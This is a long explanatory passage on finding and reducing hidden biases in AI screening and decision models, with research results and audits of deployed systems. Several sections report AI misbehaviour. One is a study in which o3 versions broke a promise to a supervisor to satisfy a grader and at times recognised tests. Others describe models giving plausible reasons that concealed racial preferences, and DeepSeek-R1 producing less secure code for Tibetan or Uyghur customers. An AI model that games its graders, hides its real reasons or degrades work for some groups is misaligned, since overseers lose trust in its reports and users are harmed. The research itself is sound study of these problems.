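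A person then has to judge what the search reports. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair, and describe a reported detail as a candidate for further review. When they ran the search on another model, Gemma-2-9B, with 281 details, it reported only one unverbalized bias, a preference for applicants who asked for small loans relative to their income. That is a good reason to approve a loan, but the model had not mentioned it.

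It is less clear whether Spanish ability is a legitimate criterion. The job description did not ask for it, but an employer might reasonably value a bilingual engineer. But if French and German make no difference to the decision, usefulness is a poor explanation for the preference. The software cannot determine whether Spanish ability is a legitimate criterion for the job, or whether formal tone is one for a loan.

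### Estimating what the search missed

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their software on planted biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve or refuse loan applications according to each of 20 details from the loan search. They tested each bias in both directions, and told the model to hide it in one version and state it openly in another, for a total of 80 cases. The software detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85 percent), identified the direction correctly each time, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because it counted related words in the financial reasoning as an admission.

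This is good evidence that the software detects a strong bias when the relevant detail is on the list it has proposed. Because every planted detail came from that list, the test doesn't measure how many biases the list misses. The planted effects were also probably much larger than the natural ones, because the instructions told the model to "always" approve or refuse.

Estimating coverage requires someone else to choose the criteria. The lender could ask loan officers, linguists and past applicants to write down 50 criteria, train a copy of the model to follow each one, and run the whole search on every copy without revealing the list. If the search found 30 of the 50, its coverage of such criteria would be about 60 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 46 to 72 percent. The lender should plant weak versions as well as strong ones, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their artificial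 disparities, because coverage at 20 points may differ greatly from coverage at 2.

The lender should also record how each search failed, since a single percentage would not show what to fix. If o3 never proposed the criterion, the lender needs a better prompt or more sample applications. If o3 proposed it but the pairs were poor, the lender needs a better editor. If the effect was too small to detect, the lender needs more data.

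People still have to think up planted criteria. Comparing two separate searches gives an estimate of the total number of criteria without a prepared list. Suppose one search finds 12 real criteria, another finds 10, and 6 appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all the criteria, so the total would be about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but two language models trained on similar text will tend to find the same criteria, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

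The lender can also measure the influence of the notes without naming any criterion, by swapping notes between applicants with the same income, debts, repayment history and loan purpose and counting how many decisions change. If the share is clearly higher than when identical applications are submitted twice, something in the notes is affecting decisions. If the effect persists among notes that match on tone, fluency and every other detail the search reported, the model is using a criterion that nobody has identified yet.

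## Training and editing models to ignore irrelevant details

Once the lender knows that tone affects its model's decisions, it can tell the model to ignore tone, edit the model's internal activity, or train the model further. Any of these may stop a known criterion from affecting decisions. The search will have missed other criteria, so a remedy is much more useful if it also weakens their influence.

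### Instructions that stop working

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Anthropic's early test of Claude 2.0 suggested that this was often enough. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked when the task looked more like real hiring. They took 111 real CVs of information technology workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white and male or female candidates, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short legal reminder to a long statement on fair hiring.

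In the simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a real company's name, office locations and description of its culture, without changing the anti-bias instructions. With Meta's details in the prompt, the racial gap in Mistral Small's interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four anti-bias instructions, and 15 points with some individual instructions. All the gaps favoured Black and female candidates, and they persisted when the researchers deleted the diversity passages from Meta's description.

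The simple test may have been too easy to reveal much. The four open models accepted 86 to 95 percent of candidates, so a name had few chances to change a decision. In the realistic version, Mistral accepted only 40 percent. The instructions may therefore have been weaker all along than they appeared in the simple test.

In another test, the researchers removed identifying details and instead signalled race through a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. They compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with two mostly white colleges in the same cities, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and other things, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

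The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. The researchers also found no mention of either when they looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision after only the name and pronouns changed. Claude accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that skills from government work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, saying in part that his experience was mainly in government and the military.

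The same instruction can also help with one trait and make results worse for another. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested how far the biases of Llama 3 8B carried over into its answers under different prompts. Asking the model to reconsider its answers reduced the carry-over for physical appearance and nationality, made no difference for age and religion, and increased it for sexual orientation.

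An instruction is the easiest remedy to extend to unnamed criteria, because the lender can write "ignore anything irrelevant to repayment". But this leaves the model to work out what is irrelevant, so it is unlikely to be more reliable than instructions that name race, which failed even though developers have worked on racial bias for years.

### Moving a trait to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried a remedy that does not depend on the model following instructions. As a language model reads text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers, so texts about women lie further along one direction than texts about men. The method has four steps:

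1. Run texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, through the model and average the internal activity for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to get a direction, u, of length 1.
3. Find how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. As the model reads a new case, shift its activity, v, so that it lies exactly at the midpoint along u.

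The formula for the last step is:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the distance of v along the direction u. If the group averages are 2 and 6, b is their midpoint, 4. The edit moves activity at 7 or 1 to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and for every token.

The researchers found the directions using invented scenarios from the Claude 2.0 study, then applied them to the real CVs. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also removed most of the preference for graduates of Black colleges, even though they had built it without using colleges. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

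After the edit, scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In early trials, setting the direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but this increase seems too large for that, since closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group's rate would increase the average by only 6 points. A lender that edited its model would need to check whether the model still refused the right people.

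Karvonen and Marks's method belongs to a family called concept erasure. One of the stricter forms of concept erasure makes the two groups' averages identical, which guarantees that no *linear* classifier can recover the trait, though nonlinear traces can survive. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) cites work on older word representations in which words with similar gender associations still clustered together after researchers removed the gender direction.

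All these methods need examples of two groups, so somebody has to name the trait. The college result shows that an edit can also work on proxies for the trait that nobody named, which is an advantage over deleting features one by one. This would help the plumber only if the model penalised informal writing as a sign of religion, because neutralising religion would not remove a general preference for formal prose. The lender could build a separate direction for tone from its formal and informal notes, but only after it had found that tone had an effect.

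### Training a model to answer both versions alike

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts much like the counterfactual pairs in an audit. One prompt is clean, and the other adds a cue that should make no difference, such as a user's guess at the answer. The developer records the model's answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the other prompt, so nobody has to supply a correct answer.

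The best evidence that this training can also work on cues it doesn't name comes from an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained the model to ignore suggestions from the user, then tested it on eight other cues. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. For the "are you sure" and answer-order rows, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra training on its own answers to prompts without cues.

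| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example has the wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks an answer | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| An irrelevant fact about an answer | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| A flawed argument for an answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| The order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
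| Average of all eight unseen cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average effect of the unseen cues fell by 37 percent, but some of that came from the extra training alone. Compared with the control, it fell by 29 percent. When the training data used one wording of the user's suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the effect of the unseen cues fell by only about 20 percent.

Training barely changed the effect of answer order, perhaps because there was no added text for the model to learn to ignore. Tone may be difficult for the same reason. The plumber's informality is spread through the whole note, so the model cannot ignore it without also ignoring the reason for the loan.

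In a later paper, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) also tried matching the model's internal activity on the two prompts instead of its answers. For stability, they matched only the text that both prompts ended with. The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with users. To match internal activity on a formal and an informal application, the lender would probably have to put the note first, so that both versions ended with the same figures.

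Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, found that models trained on answers recorded in advance tended to memorise the surface form of the examples. In their version, the model writes a fresh answer to the prompt with the cue, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each token. Training then reduces the difference:

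δₜ = log π(yₜ | earlier tokens, prompt with cue) − log π₀(yₜ | earlier tokens, clean prompt)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the frozen copy and yₜ is the next token of the answer. The new version reduced sycophantic answers from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for the older method. In one case, the older method also caused a 28-point drop on a mathematics test, which the new version largely avoided.

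This work does not yet deal directly with lending. According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), earlier experiments had covered only sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, suggests that developers could define a similar objective for bias, but its worked example is also sycophancy.

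The closest test of a case like tone had discouraging results. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied seven consistency methods to models with planted faults. The training reduced reliance on a spurious correlation in 86 of 173 comparisons, no better than chance. It reduced sycophancy in only 43 of 174 and usually made it worse, but it reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring system, in 63 percent of comparisons.

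One possible reason is that consistency training copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. A user's wrong guess is an addition to the prompt, so the prompt without it is the natural clean version. With a formal and an informal note, neither is naturally the clean version. If the lender trains the model to treat informal notes as it treats formal ones, the plumber gets the loan. Training it to treat formal notes as it treats informal ones would make it equally consistent, but it would refuse the loan in both cases.

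### Correcting the reward model

If the screening model learned its preference for polished prose from a reward model, the lender might do better to correct the reward model before using it in training. Fein and colleagues tried this on five reward models they had tested for known biases. For each bias, they built pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They found the direction that separated the two kinds of answer and removed it from the reward model's last layer before the model calculated a score.

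The correction reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and, in most of the models, the position of an answer in a list. Developers had trained some newer reward models not to favour long answers, and these models now sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The correction reduced this bias too. With all three corrections combined, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

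Sycophancy was hard to correct. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, a wrong suggestion from the user made them prefer the wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. They put the reward models' preferences for the writing styles of particular language models in the same category, because style is mixed up with content. Formality could be a simple feature, like length, or mixed up with content, like style, and the lender would have to run the experiment to find out.

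Retraining a reward model on more human judgements may eventually weaken preferences that nobody has named. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* studied reward models trained on the same comparisons but built on different language models. Those built on Llama ranked words such as "freedom" higher, while those built on Gemma preferred words such as "love". This difference had mostly disappeared after about 100,000 comparisons, though nobody had chosen the data to remove it. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two at that point. The result also shows only that the Llama and Gemma models became more alike, which could happen if both moved towards a bias in the human judgements.

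### General principles and written policies

Training on a broad principle seems the most natural way to cover impermissible reasons that are not listed. Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models using feedback from an AI that followed a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to avoid several kinds of harmful behaviour not named in the principle, such as expressing a desire for power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

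This supports Anthropic's preference for general values, but mainly for behaviour that most people recognise as bad. Favouring a well-written loan application is different because a model may classify it as good judgement. The principle "be fair" would not correct this unless the model already classified tone as irrelevant.

Developers can also train a model to reason about a written policy. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan and colleagues (2024) taught OpenAI models to recall the relevant parts of the company's safety policies and apply them before answering. The models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests. A policy can contain an open-ended clause, so in principle this method could cover reasons that nobody listed.

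However, a model can only check the reasons it has considered against the policy. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet never wrote that it was taking race into account, so if it had checked its explanation against a policy forbidding racial discrimination, it would have found nothing wrong.

### Effects on traits outside the target

Removing one bias might reduce others or make them worse. Few studies have tested this directly in language models. The studies by Chand and colleagues and by Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (*Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, 2026) both measure effects on other familiar traits, not on criteria such as tone.

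Chand and colleagues applied four remedies to ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each remedy targeted bias about race, gender, religion or profession, for a total of 160 experiments, and the researchers then measured all four. The score they used combines coherence with bias:

score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

Here s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The score improved significantly on the targeted trait in only 20.6 percent of experiments. On the other traits, it worsened significantly in 31.5 percent of the measurements.

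The score can fall even when bias decreases, because it also depends on coherence. A model with coherence of 90 that prefers the stereotype 60 percent of the time scores 72. If a remedy brings that preference to exactly 50 percent but reduces coherence to 70, the score falls to 70 even though the model no longer favours the stereotype. The results for religion are less certain because the test contained only 78 examples about it.

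Paraschou and colleagues trained three models to avoid gender stereotypes, then tested them on nine traits. Overall accuracy improved for every trait, which suggests that learning about one stereotype helped with others. But some of this improvement was superficial. Mistral 7B, for example, became better at answering in the required format. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark.

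The results were worse on questions where the right answer was "unknown" because the text did not contain enough information. On these, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 8B also became less accurate about sexual orientation and disability. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

Training can also strengthen a trait that nobody intended to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small simulated model that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Only answer quality earned reward, but some answers also had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. Its frequency could not change if no answer had it.

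The lender could run into this while trying to fix something else. Suppose it rewards the model for treating religious groups equally, and the answers that earn the most reward also praise clear writing. Training might then strengthen the model's preference for formal notes. After training, the lender would have to repeat its audit of unlisted criteria as well as check that the religious bias had gone.

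### Learning to satisfy the test

A model that treats pairs alike after training may have stopped using tone, or it may have learned that its graders check for tone. Both models behave the same way in training, where the grader rewards equal treatment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

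To test whether a model was seeking reward, researchers trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish. If each copy follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is seeking reward.

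The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, later versions also adapted more to what they believed the grader rewarded. The trend was weaker in two of the four main sets of tasks.

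These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The method is also imperfect. The researchers tested it on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it failed to show that the user-pleasing model put users ahead of the grader.

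Højmark and colleagues explain why more training may not solve the problem. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks, so training has nothing to penalise. When it guesses wrongly, training may only correct its beliefs about what the grader checks in that setting. They cite a 2025 study, which some of them co-wrote, in which alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

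A model may learn to treat names and tone carefully because auditors vary them. It could then pass every test on the lender's list and still rely on other irrelevant details. To check for this, the lender can divide the 50 criteria that its loan officers, linguists and past applicants wrote down for the planted-bias test. It could train the model to ignore 30 of them and measure how much the model's reliance on the other 20 falls, with each application in a separate session. If reliance falls only for the first 30, the training has not generalised beyond the criteria it targeted.

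A drop in all 50 would be better evidence, though the model might still behave differently if it thought nobody was grading it. The lender could check this by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy of the model would read documents saying that graders reward ignoring tone while the lender's managers want it considered, and the other copy would read the reverse. If the model had stopped using tone, both copies should treat the plumber's note the same way. This test can still fail, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes sided with the user because they recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test.

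## What audits and investigations of deployed systems have found

A model that passes its tests may still treat real applicants badly, because their files differ from the ones the tester wrote. Regulators, journalists, security researchers and developers have examined deployed systems. They can see real cases and real harm, but they usually can't change one detail of a case and run it again.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

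In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a model that scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors. A high score could lead an official to investigate the parent. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In a scandal that brought down the government, the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, as Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports.

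The Dutch data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, seven years after the model's introduction. Officials should have deleted records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 they still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator said that a second nationality had no role in assessing a claim. It later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

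The regulator could examine how officials stored and used nationality, so it did not have to infer the criterion from a pattern of refusals. Measuring the effect took until 2022, when the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published an analysis of every application from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks. The disparity was far larger for some kinds of check. For selection by the risk model, Equinet gives odds ratios of 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. If the model had selected 1 percent of parents of Dutch descent, an odds ratio of 8.39 would mean that it selected about 7.8 percent of parents of foreign descent.

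Those ratios alone would not prove that nationality caused the selections, since the two groups of parents may have differed in other ways that affected their scores. The case is strong because investigators also had direct evidence that nationality was a criterion.

Nationality could also affect the score indirectly. The tax authorities kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a parent's risk score. The AI Incident Database cites an audit that found officials had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance", particularly Turkish and Moroccan nationals. If nationality had been deleted from the model, the blacklist would still have acted as a proxy for it.

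### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of failure with Smart Check, a model that judged which welfare applications deserved investigation. None of its 15 features explicitly recorded sex, ethnicity or another protected trait, and the designers knew that some features might be proxies. They also chose a type of model whose calculations people can inspect. A council of welfare recipients consulted by the city still sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

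The city trained the model on past investigations, so any prejudice in its caseworkers' judgements could carry over to the model. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later spent eight months analysing the results. The table compares how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

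| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

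To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western nationals who had merited investigation and to non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to the other two groups. In a repeat of the test, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But it still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the correction widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

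From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and most of the biases reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that proved justified hardly improved. The city shelved the project that November.

Lighthouse Reports can partly explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of welfare recipients, so the cut-off for flagging was probably too low. A low cut-off wouldn't explain why the biases changed direction. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. Whether an applicant counted as wrongly flagged also depended on the investigators' opinions, so if they had become more lenient towards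 Dutch applicants, the model would have appeared to wrongly flag more of them.

The pilot is good evidence that a correction that works on one year's applicants can fail on the next year's. The tests compared results for groups but did not trace the differences to any of the 15 features, so the pilot is not evidence that the system used an impermissible reason.

### Less secure code for Tibet

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, which reported a disparity that ordinary fairness tests would not have covered. CrowdStrike had tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for public download in January 2025.

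The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added details about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs", that were irrelevant to the code required. They tried 121 combinations of these details, including one with no details, and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 requests in total. Another language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of the 85 answers that a person had also scored.

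DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though it is closer to 43. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

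Each combination produced 250 answers, so the Tibet figure of 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, and the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 100. The Tibet figure is also the most striking of 121 combinations, so it likely overstates the true effect. The pattern recurs across several politically sensitive groups, which is better evidence than this single figure.

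DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its chain of thought contained a plan for a full answer, followed by a remark that the group was sensitive, and the model then refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without an external filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

CrowdStrike doesn't know why the code got worse, but its researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that political training taught the model to associate certain names with negative qualities, and that this association spread to its programming. The model may instead have imitated its training data, if text that mentions Tibet or Uyghurs alongside code happened to contain worse code. Refusals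 could also distort the comparison for Falun Gong, because the tasks the model agreed to do may have been harder to do securely than those it refused.

CrowdStrike's test was a controlled experiment on a released model, and it doesn't show how often real customers received worse code. CrowdStrike didn't need DeepSeek's permission because the model was free to download. Ethnicity and religion were already on most lists of forbidden grounds, but nobody had thought to check whether they affected the quality of code, since auditors usually look at approvals and scores.

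### How ChatGPT answered people with different names

The applicants and parents in the earlier examples did not use the model themselves. In 2024 OpenAI studied fairness to the user, which it calls first-person fairness. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers to them under names that suggested different sexes and races.

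In one public example, the prompt was "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The answers differed markedly between users named Ashley and Anthony. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype. Since random variation can produce such pairs, they subtracted the rate of pairs with the opposite pattern from the rate of pairs that fitted the stereotype.

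The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality across 100,000 random chats. The average rate of harmful gender stereotypes was well below 1 percent in every field they examined, and was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters. The correlation was only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names, so the findings on race are less reliable.

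The researchers also had GPT-4o list differences between two sets of answers without telling it which names had produced which set. It rated the explanations given to women's names as simpler in 53 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. This part of the study could find effects of bias that the researchers hadn't specified, but it tested only one cause, names, which they had chosen in advance. Human raters agreed only weakly with GPT-4o about features such as simple language.

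Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that changing names cannot reveal biases that arise because groups write differently or ask about different things. If ChatGPT gave worse answers to people who wrote like the plumber, this study would have missed it. Outsiders cannot repeat the main analysis because the chats are private.

OpenAI has since turned the study into a routine test with more than 600 prompts, but it compares only male and female names. In April 2026 OpenAI reported scores of 1.28 percent for GPT-5.1, 1.00 percent for GPT-5.2, 0.88 percent for GPT-5.4 and 1.12 percent for GPT-5.5 (lower is better). OpenAI divides the raw results by ten because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. GPT-5.5's score was statistically indistinguishable from the other three, so the figures show no clear trend. OpenAI picked the prompts because they had produced biased answers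 from GPT-4o-mini, so a newer model that is biased on different prompts could still score well. OpenAI was still using the test in mid-2026, for GPT-5.6.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates. The audit calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

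Like subgroup auditing, such an audit covers only groups that somebody has named. It leaves out religion, age and disability as well as writing style.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law and in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had found one potential violation among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were possible failures to follow the law, not findings of discrimination. The agency had particular trouble with employers that neither posted an audit nor disclosed their use of AI, because it had little way of knowing that an audit was missing.

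### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can use a lawsuit to obtain records that an employer or software company would not publish. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him on all three grounds. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

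The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that the proposed classes would include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers. Two companies built the three features at issue using different data, and each employer switches them on and configures them for itself. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age claim. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

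Workday's point about configuration is serious, because if one employer uses a feature to rank candidates and another ignores it, their combined figures may reveal little about either. But splitting the group would make a modest bias almost impossible to prove. Researchers needed more than 80,000 applications from invented applicants to measure a gap of about two percentage points, far more than any one person would submit. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and rejected applicants may not know whether it scored them.

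### Why real decisions are hard to interpret

The cases differ in who investigated and how long it took, but nearly all the criteria were already on somebody's list.

| System | Who investigated | Time to a published finding | On a list beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Regulator, then human rights institute | 7 years from introduction | Yes: nationality and descent |
| Smart Check | City, then journalists | Bias found before and during a three-month pilot | Yes: nationality and sex |
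| DeepSeek-R1 | Security company | 10 months from release | Mostly: ethnicity and religion, but not a link to Tibet |
| ChatGPT | Its developer | Nearly 2 years from launch | Yes: sex and race |
| Workday's tools | Applicants, through a lawsuit | None after more than 3 years | Yes: race, sex, age and disability |

This doesn't mean that deployed systems rarely use unlisted criteria. Investigators compare the groups they already suspect are at a disadvantage, and CrowdStrike admits that the political biases it found were somewhat easy to anticipate. Anticipating a bias can still be useful. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that officials in Rotterdam could have spotted racial and gender bias in a welfare-fraud model before using it, by examining its categories against the history of the Dutch welfare system. Examining categories would not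 have helped with a free-text note.

Access also affects what investigators find. In other investigations, Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material, but Amsterdam supplied it at once. Privacy law still prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, but they had to trust the city's figures. Operators willing to open their systems may also be the ones that took the most care, so published audits may make deployed systems look fairer than they are.

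The lender has plenty of real decisions to study but could not repeat the Dutch institute's comparison because it has no data on its applicants' religion. It can compare approval rates for formal and informal writers, though the result may mislead. Suppose the model approves 30 percent of applicants on low incomes and 70 percent of the rest, whatever their tone. If half of informal writers and a quarter of formal writers have low incomes, the model will approve 50 percent of informal writers and 60 percent of formal writers, a gap due entirely to income.

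Comparing people with the same income removes that gap, but adjusting for the wrong factor can hide discrimination. If the Dutch institute had compared only parents with the same blacklist status, it would have hidden part of the effect it was looking for, because officials had blacklisted people partly because of their origin.

A lender that controls its own system can avoid these problems by running an experiment as part of its ordinary business. Software could rewrite a random half of incoming notes in plain, formal prose before the model reads them, while a person checks a sample to confirm the facts have not changed. Because the split is random, the two halves should have a similar mix of incomes and religions, even though the lender never records anyone's religion. If informal writers are approved more often when the software rewrites their notes, their writing style was reducing their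 chances of getting a loan.
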